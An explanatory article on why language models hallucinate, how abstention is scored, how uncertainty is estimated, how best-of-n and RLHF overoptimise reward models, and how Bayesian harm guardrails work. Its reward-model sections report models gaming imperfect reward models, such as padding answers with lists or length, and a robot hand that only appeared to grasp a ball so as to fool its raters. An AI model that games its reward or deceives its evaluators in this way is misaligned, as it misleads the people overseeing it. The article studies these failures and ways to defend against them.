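Rarity doesn't explain every false statement. Most publications are mentioned in many places, so the bound predicts few invented references, yet invented references have been a prominent problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

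### Grading that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers could teach models to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, so even a blind guess beats abstaining on average. Kalai and colleagues found this scoring in nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to select models that guess.

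OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post that accompanies the paper, compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows below show what each model would score per 100 questions if the penalty for each error were 0, 1 or 3 points.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
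| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score if an error loses 1 point | −51 | −4 |
| Score if an error loses 3 points | −201 | −56 |

The older model wins on accuracy, although it makes almost three times as many errors. A small penalty reverses the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

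p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than the confidence target, t, so a model should answer above the target and abstain below it. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. This is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1/(1 − t) points.

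"Why Language Models Hallucinate" adds to older penalty schemes mainly by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. A model can then guess freely in a quiz and be careful with a medical question. The paper acknowledges that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, and that points are only a rough measure of harm. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when wrong answers aren't penalized, a guess still scores better than "I don't know" whenever the search finds nothing.

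### Reading uncertainty from a language model

A model that abstains when p is below a target needs an estimate of p. The most direct source is the probability it assigns to each token. Multiplying these gives the probability of one wording of an answer, but the same answer can be worded in several ways. A model might give "3 July" 30%, "July 3" 30% and "the third of July" 20%, so the date gets 80% in total but no single wording gets more than 30%. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. Kalai and Vempala report OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later training, but that exam wasn't designed to test rare facts.

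A user can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, or to answer only above a certain confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the second approach on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added scoring rules to the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, many of which concern obscure people and events. The models abstained more often as the confidence target rose. But at targets of 75% and 90%, all four had negative scores, which is worse than if they had never answered. A negative score at the 90% target means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

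Semantic entropy uses agreement among sampled answers, grouped by meaning:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output.
2. Use a language model to put answers with the same meaning into one group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups' shares.

"Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" form one group, with an entropy of zero. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave form three groups, with an entropy of 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers.

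Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed how well confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy rated a right answer as more certain than a wrong one 79% of the time, averaged over 30 combinations of model and task. In another study, GPT-4o-mini's confidence signals did so only 68% to 72% of the time on biographies, which Yona and colleagues consider closer to the problem of rare facts.

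Bayesian low-rank adaptation can estimate a language model's uncertainty with far less computation than training an ensemble of whole models. Low-rank adaptation retrains a model for a particular task by keeping the original weights fixed and adding the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while an addition of rank 8 needs only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The Bayesian version estimates a posterior distribution over these added numbers, for instance with a Laplace approximation, and averages the predictions of several draws.

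The method is weak on rare facts because every draw shares the same fixed weights, which hold most of what the model learned from its original training text. The posterior can represent doubt about what the model learned from a few hundred examples of a new task. If the fixed weights already produce a wrong birthday with high confidence, small additions fitted to other questions may leave that answer unchanged in every draw.

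Even a well-calibrated model can have to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones, because confidence can match accuracy on average without separating right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% that gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 71% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers, which would leave 360 of the 750 right answers in every 1,000. When the model ranked right answers above wrong ones 85% of the time, it still lost about 28% of them. The loss fell below 5% only when the ranking was correct at least 95% of the time.

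### Abstention in 2026

Models became much better at rare facts during 2026, and some became much more willing to abstain. The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models on difficult factual questions with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The benchmark adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining, with final scores scaled to between −100 and 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones.

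| | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| December 2026 | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 4% (Gemini 4) |

The hallucination rate in this test is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong, partly right and abstaining responses combined. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The two rows therefore aren't directly comparable, but the change can't explain the improvement.

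Claude Fable 5.2 also had the highest overall score, 67, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). It answered 79% of the questions correctly, so a score of 67 implies that it got about 12% wrong and abstained or answered partially on the other 9%. About 87% of its full answers were right, but it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the same answers would score about −29, although a model told of that penalty might abstain more.

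The two Gemini 4 versions with the lowest hallucination rate rarely gave a wrong answer when they didn't have the right one. If such a model lacked the answer to 40% of the questions, it would give a wrong answer to fewer than 2% of them. But a low rate doesn't imply much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A hospital or law firm would want to know both how often a model answers and how often those answers are right.

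### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy can expose an error only if the model's answers vary. If the model gives the same wrong date ten times, the entropy is zero, as it is for a well-known fact.

The SimpleQA experiment with four models gives a rough idea of how common the two kinds of error are. Kalai and colleagues also had each model answer every question twice and judge whether its two answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they weren't. The share of wrong answers is the reported score without a penalty minus the reported score with a 1-point penalty.

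| | Right: single answer | Right: after the check | Wrong: single answer | Wrong: after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For the first three models, the check removed about two-thirds of the errors, along with some right answers. It removed only a third of the errors for Claude Opus 4.5. That model had abstained on about a third of the questions before the check, compared with 7% or less for the others, so it may already have withheld many of its less stable guesses. Even when GPT-5's two answers agreed, they were wrong about a quarter of the time.

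More samples would catch some of these errors. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 70% of the time, two samples will both give it 49% of the time, but ten samples will all give it only 3% of the time. If it gives that answer 99.9% of the time, ten samples will still all give it 99% of the time.

Such stable errors can arise when the training text repeats a false claim, or when a model confuses an obscure person with a famous namesake. An ensemble might not expose them either, since networks trained on the same text could learn the same mistake. For this reason, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that better calibration and abstention can't repair a wrong internal model of the world. Yona and colleagues largely agree. They note that models trained to confess to deliberate rule-breaking didn't carry this ability over to factual errors, perhaps because nothing inside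 the model marks these as errors.

They therefore recommend the more modest aim of matching a model's wording to its internal uncertainty. A model that would give a different date if asked again should say that it is guessing. This would make unstable errors much less harmful and keep the correct answers that abstention would lose, but stable errors, which the model repeats each time, would still sound certain.

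Looking facts up in a reliable source can correct stable errors, but a system that searches only when it is uncertain won't look up facts it is confidently wrong about. Developers can at least measure the problem by checking a random sample of confident answers. If 300 such answers contained no errors, the zero-failure bound would put the average error rate for confident answers at no more than 1%. Few of the 300 would concern rarely mentioned people or events, so developers would have to sample questions about those separately.

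## Reward models under optimisation

Random checks find rare errors only as often as those errors occur. But developers of language models often search for the answers that a reward model scores highest, and this search tends to find the reward model's errors.

The scoring program is usually a reward model, a neural network trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and training adjusts the network until the differences between its scores match their choices:

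P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

A lead of 3 points means a 95% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model itself to produce high-scoring answers.

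### Why a search finds the errors

Suppose a reward model scores most answers accurately, but 1 in 1,000 answers is a bad one that it scores above every good answer. A random sample of n answers contains at least one of these bad answers with probability 1 − 0.999^n, and best-of-n then returns one of them.

| Answers in the pool | Chance of returning a badly overrated answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
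| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

A tester who checked 300 random answers would have a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong with this reward model.

Small, ordinary errors can also produce a large overestimate when the highest-scoring answer is selected from many. Suppose all answers are equally good and their scores differ only by random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the highest of 10 scores is too high by 1.5 on average, and the highest of 1,000 by 3.2. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) connects this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value most.

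Picking the highest-scoring answer still helps if the answers differ in quality. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will then, on average, have a score 4.6 above the mean and a true quality 2.3 above the mean. Half of its lead is error, but a larger pool would still give a better answer on average.

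### When more search makes answers worse

With real reward models, quality can eventually fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, which they call overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold one.

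They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of answers before and after:

KL = Σ P(answer after) × log [P(answer after) / P(answer before)]

For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.19 for the better of two answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000. As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

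best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with pools of up to 60,000. Under that formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the gain peaked when choosing from 32 answers, the reward model's top choice from 60,000 would be no better on average than a random answer.

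Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A larger language model started from a higher gold score but didn't overoptimise more. Normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, because more search would always help if it did. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model might keep rewarding length after it stopped being useful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

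### Penalising disagreement

If several reward models make different errors, an answer that one of them overrates should make them disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic, because disagreement lowers the combined score. A made-up example with five reward models shows the difference:

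| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean prefers the second answer to the first, and the pessimistic rules don't. All three rules prefer the last answer to both.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five much smaller reward models. In some tests they reversed 25% of the preference labels, because human raters often disagree. When best-of-n chose from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy, but the pessimistic rules showed none with either set of labels.

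In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to eliminate it, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, the variance between the five scores rose about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only about 20% during training with the variance penalty. Uncertainty therefore rose where the search found errors, at least those that the five models didn't share.

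### Errors that all the models share

Developers usually build a reward model by fine-tuning a language model, pretrained on general text, on preferences. Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data, so all five models in an ensemble started from the same pretrained network.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied the pretraining seed too. They pretrained five networks from scratch, each with different starting weights and a different sample of text, and fine-tuned each five times. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

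They differed much more on selected answers. Eisenstein and colleagues had one reward model choose the best of 64 summaries and then scored its choice with the others:

| Scored by | Random summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

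Models with different pretraining from the model used for selection estimated the gain to be 0.53 points lower than that model did. Models with the same pretraining estimated it to be only 0.25 points lower, so they detected less than half of that overestimate. All the models may still have overestimated the gain to some extent, because they were trained on the same preference data.

Ensembles with different pretraining also worked better in RLHF. The next table shows how a much larger reward model scored a chatbot trained against the smallest ones. The ensembles use the mean of five scores.

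| KL penalty | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Different pretraining prevented most of the collapse under the weakest penalty, but quality still fell from its peak. Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain mean usually did about as well as the pessimistic rules, or better.

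All the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the chatbot's preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the chatbot's answers were. In another task, summaries doubled in length. In a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

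More models help little if their errors are strongly correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of models:

effective number = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

J is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than two independent ones.

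Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Five scores of 8 could come from an answer of quality 8 with no error, or from an answer of quality 1 that all five models overrate by 7. Separating the two cases takes an outside measure of quality or a further assumption. A single outside judge isn't enough to measure the shared error, because the judge's noise can't be distinguished from it. Two judges with independent errors can be enough, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a language model from a different family.

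### When a penalty for drift fails

RLHF usually includes a penalty on KL divergence from the original language model, to keep answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate. The training objective is:

average score − λ × KL

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses the known result that the best possible training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 scores 7 points too high and all the others have equal scores. A strong enough penalty limits the effect of an error this size. After training, the overrated answer appears 3% of the time if λ is 2, 52% if λ is 1 and 99.9% if λ is 0.5.

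A KL penalty may not control reward-model errors that have no practical limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that, with heavy-tailed error, a language model can reach any average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence.

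In the proof, answers with an error of at least t appear with probability c/t, which adds about c or more to the average score. The table gives the KL divergence for c = 10 with one heavy-tailed and one light-tailed distribution.

| Error t | How often the answer appears | KL if P(error > t) = 1/t² | KL if P(error > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
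| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

In the bottom row, the language model gives an answer that the reward model greatly overrates once in 1,000 times and otherwise behaves normally. With heavy tails, this takes less drift than choosing the better of two answers, so it incurs little penalty. The average score rises by at least 10, but average quality barely changes. With light tails, the same rise in score takes as much drift as choosing the best of 60,000 answers.

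Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such language models exist, but not that training would produce them. A cap on the reward rules them out. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty does lead to better answers. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and future reward models could have heavier tails.

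Best-of-n sampling is less exposed to reward-model error, because it can make any answer at most n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the selected answer's score grows no faster than a power of log n. Even with this limit, the selected answer may have scored highest entirely because of error.

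### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model gives a distribution over scores instead of a single score. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) does this with a Laplace approximation over low-rank additions to the weights, and lowers an answer's score when the distribution is wide. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general pessimistic rule for using such a distribution:

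combined score = −λ × log(average of e^(−score/λ))

Here λ is again the strength of the KL penalty. The rule approaches the mean score when λ is large and the minimum score when λ is close to zero. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean approximates the rule well when disagreement is small. For the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 9 with λ = 1, the full rule gives 1.2, while the approximation gives −2.5, which is lower than any of the scores. If all five models wrongly give 8, the full rule also gives 8.

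Other recent papers also report less overoptimisation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds each reward score from a few non-negative factors to suppress misleading cues such as length. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction to estimate uncertainty and adjusts the influence of uncertain scores during training. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trains a language model to find answers that one reward model scores high and another scores low. This exposes errors before deployment, but not errors that both reward models share.

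*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) limits the search with HedgeTune, a method that looks for the amount of selection at which true quality peaks. HedgeTune clearly beat ordinary best-of-n in experiments.

There is still little evidence on which uncertainty estimates stay reliable under optimisation. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared ensembles, dropout and Bayesian linear layers on reward models with up to 32 billion parameters, and found that no method was consistently best. In the models examined for calibration, all the methods had an expected calibration error below 0.1 on a fixed set of comparisons. The study deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so it didn't test the estimates on answers that an optimiser had selected.

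### Calibration on selected answers

Uncertainty estimates that are calibrated on random inputs may be miscalibrated on inputs chosen by a search. Rare overconfident errors hardly affect the calibration error, as in the earlier example of a million inputs, but a large enough search will usually return one.

Best-of-n would be safe with a reward model that was calibrated at every score, because the selection depends only on the scores. In the earlier example where half of the winner's lead was error, such a model would give 2.3 instead of 4.6. A Bayesian posterior makes this adjustment automatically if it is correctly specified, but a misspecified one can be wrong on exactly the answers that the search selects. RLHF is harder still because it changes which answers the language model produces, so an answer that scores 5 after training may be of a different kind from those that scored 5 before.

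The same problem occurs outside language models. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard evaluation method, which relies on a predictive model, still reported employment gains of around 60%. They also proved that large false gains can occur even if the model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, and a separate model trained on separate data evaluates the decisions.

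Conformal prediction needs a correction too, because selected inputs aren't exchangeable with random ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) provides one for proteins that scientists choose using a model's own predictions.

Developers can also collect new human comparisons on the optimised answers and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a fixed amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd × log k. Retraining doesn't help if the people comparing the answers are also wrong. In an early experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

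## A Bayesian bound on harm, tested on an exploding bandit

Taking the lowest score from several reward models protects against an error only if at least one of them doesn't share it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar worst-case reasoning to a Bayesian posterior and prove a limit on the probability of harm. They propose a guardrail that checks each action before it is taken and blocks it if its estimated risk is too high.

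### A dissenter on the committee

Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world that fits the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, those who are wrong can outvote the one who is right. Suppose nine members put the probability of a disaster at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 90%. The average is 9.1%, so a system that blocks actions when the estimated probability is above 10% would allow this one. The highest estimate can't be lower than the correct member's, whoever that is.

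Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave a smaller example in his 2023 talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. A robot faces two doors and has two equally probable theories. Under one, going left kills people and going right leads to cake. Under the other, the cake is on the left and there is nothing on the right. A robot that acts on a single theory might go left and kill someone, while one that considers both will go right.

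For any action, some conceivable theory predicts disaster, so a guardrail that considered every theory would block every action. The guardrail therefore uses the posterior to select the theories plausible enough to block an action on their own.

### When the data are independent

In this framework, a theory assigns probabilities to all the observations and a probability of harm to every action in every context. The results assume realizability, which means that the true theory is among the candidates and has a nonzero prior.

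The simpler of the paper's two main results applies when observations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The posterior probability of the true theory then tends to 100%. For each proposed action, the guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm as its estimate. After enough observations, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm, because once the true theory has the highest posterior, another theory can have a larger product only if its probability of harm is higher.

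Nobody knows how many observations are enough. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival by the KL divergence between the two, so the odds grow slowly if the rival makes almost the same predictions. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 1% and gives an action a 50% chance of harm, while a rival has a posterior of 99% and gives a 2% chance. Multiplying each posterior by its chance of harm gives 0.005 for the true theory and 0.0198 for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's 2% instead of the true 50%.

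Independence is also unrealistic for an agent, because its actions affect what it observes next.

### A floor under the true theory

The paper's more general result drops the assumption of independence. The posterior probability of the true theory may then never approach 100%, but it is unlikely to fall very far. The proof tracks the reciprocal of this probability.

Suppose a coin is fair, and a rival theory gives heads a 90% chance. Both theories start at 50%, so the inverse of the true theory's posterior starts at 2. Heads would lower that posterior to 0.5/1.4, or 36%, and raise its inverse to 2.8. Tails would raise the posterior to 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and lower the inverse to 1.2. Because the coin is fair, the expected inverse after one toss is (2.8 + 1.2)/2 = 2, its starting value.

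This is no coincidence. Write p\*(z) for the true probability of the next observation z, and p̄(z) for the average forecast of all the theories. Bayes' rule multiplies the inverse by p̄(z)/p\*(z), so its expected next value is:

Σ p\*(z) × [p̄(z) / p\*(z)] / posterior = Σ p̄(z) / posterior ≤ 1 / posterior

The true probabilities cancel, and the average forecasts sum to at most 1 over the possible observations. A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, whatever has happened so far.

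Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits how high such a quantity can go if it is never negative. The chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of growing twentyfold, an investor could buy the stock, wait for that moment to sell, and expect a profit. Setting k = 1/δ gives the floor:

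with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ × its prior

If the true theory has a prior of 10%, there is a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.5%, however long the system runs.

No general argument could improve this bound much. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and gives the first observation a probability of 5%, while its only rival treats that observation as certain. The observation occurs one time in 20, and the true theory's posterior then drops to about 0.05%. It stays there forever if the two theories make identical predictions from then on.

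### The bound on harm

The floor determines which theories get a veto. The guardrail ranks them by posterior probability and keeps a theory if:

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all higher-ranked theories)

The theories it keeps form the credible set. A smaller α keeps more of them. The paper's main result, Proposition 4.5, applies if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every action at every time:

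true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the credible set

This follows from the floor. The sum in brackets is at most 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is always in the set, and the true theory's posterior probably never falls below α.

Suppose there are three theories about a proposed action.

| Theory | Posterior | Posterior ÷ running total | Probability of harm |
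|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.082 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0.012 = 0.0145. With α = 0.05, the credible set contains A and B, so the bound is 0.02. With α = 0.01, it also contains C, and the bound is 0.6. If the system blocks actions whose estimated risk is above 0.05, it allows this one when it uses the average or the bound with α = 0.05, but blocks it when it uses the bound with α = 0.01. The rule for independent data would block it too, because C has the largest product of posterior and probability of harm.

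If C is true, the average lets through an action with a 60% chance of harm. If A is true, the cautious setting blocks an action that causes harm one time in a thousand. α also determines the strength of the guarantee. If each theory had a prior of one third, the bound would hold with probability up to 97% for α = 0.01, but only up to 85% for α = 0.05.

The bound covers all possible actions at once, so an agent that searches through thousands of them can't find one whose risk exceeds the bound unless the bound has already failed, which is unlikely. This is a large advantage over reward models, because a search tends to find their errors, but it depends on exact posteriors. The bound also applies to each individual action, whereas conformal prediction's guarantee holds only on average.

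Even when the risk of each action is limited, the total risk can be large. If 25 successive actions each have a 5% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm is 72%. Keeping the total below 1% would require a threshold of about 0.04% per action.

### Ten arms and an explosion

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. Each of the ten arms had ten features that the agent could see, each with a value of 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted towards the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of counted features with a value of 1, and each reward also included random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each possible hidden list was a theory, and all had the same prior probability. There were only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, theories,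 so a computer could calculate the posterior exactly.

The bandit exploded, ending the episode, if a single reward exceeded a threshold. The threshold was the expected value of the best arm's average reward. An arm whose average was exactly at the threshold caused an explosion on half of its pulls, and one whose average was two points lower did so on about 2%. The arms with the highest average rewards were therefore the most dangerous. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards but chose with some randomness. If there was no explosion, the episode ended after 25 steps or once the guardrail had blocked every arm.

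The experiment compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes, with different thresholds for blocking an action.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory ("cheating") | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
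| Credible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocked almost everything |
| Credible set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average | Similar to the posterior average |
| Credible set, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely blocked anything | Higher up to a point |
| Rule for independent data | Few, as with α near 0 | Low, as with α near 0 |

Even perfect knowledge didn't prevent deaths at a 10% threshold, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk would kill the agent 93% of the time. At that threshold, a high α eventually also reduced the reward, since early explosions cut episodes short.

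Intermediate values of α were not clearly better than the simple average. Sometimes they led to more deaths and less reward, and sometimes to the opposite. Using the credible set was clearly safer only when it made the agent so cautious that it achieved little.

A separate test measured how often the bound held when the agent chose arms at random, with no blocking and no deaths. The theorem guarantees that the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − α/prior, and the prior here is 1/1,024. That guarantee is about 90% for α = 0.0001 and disappears once α is above about 0.001. For larger values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees.

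Like average calibration, the good overall frequency hid failures on the cases that mattered most. When the true probability of harm was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated it if α was large. The overall figure was good because the guardrail tended to overestimate the risk of less dangerous actions.

The bandit was also a favourable test because the true theory was always among the 1,024, its prior was known, the posterior was exact, and harm was clearly defined as an explosion.

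### Pessimistic agents

Michael Cohen, who co-wrote the paper, had already used a similar argument with Marcus Hutter. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that needs no definition of harm. The agent adds models of the world to a set, most probable first, until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It then follows the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. With the posteriors in the three-theory example, β = 0.95 would keep A and B, and β = 0.99 would keep all three. The agent sometimes lets a trusted mentor, such as a human, choose the action, and always does so when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

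Such an agent will probably never be the first to cause an event E that has no precedent. The proof uses a "doom" model, which matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. No observation before E can count against the doom model without counting equally against the true one. The floor under the true model's posterior is therefore also a floor under the doom model's. If β is high enough, the doom model stays in the agent's set, so any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The probability that the agent causes E first is at most:

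(1 − β) / prior of the doom model

If that prior is 0.001, β = 0.99999 keeps the probability at or below 1%. The event must also be simple enough for the models to recognise, but the designers don't have to describe it.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. The drawback is that it avoids new things whether they are good or bad. A guardrail with a definition of harm can allow new things that are harmless.

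Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L. An agent that already gets good rewards therefore has little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. The agent hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% probability of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger the handover.

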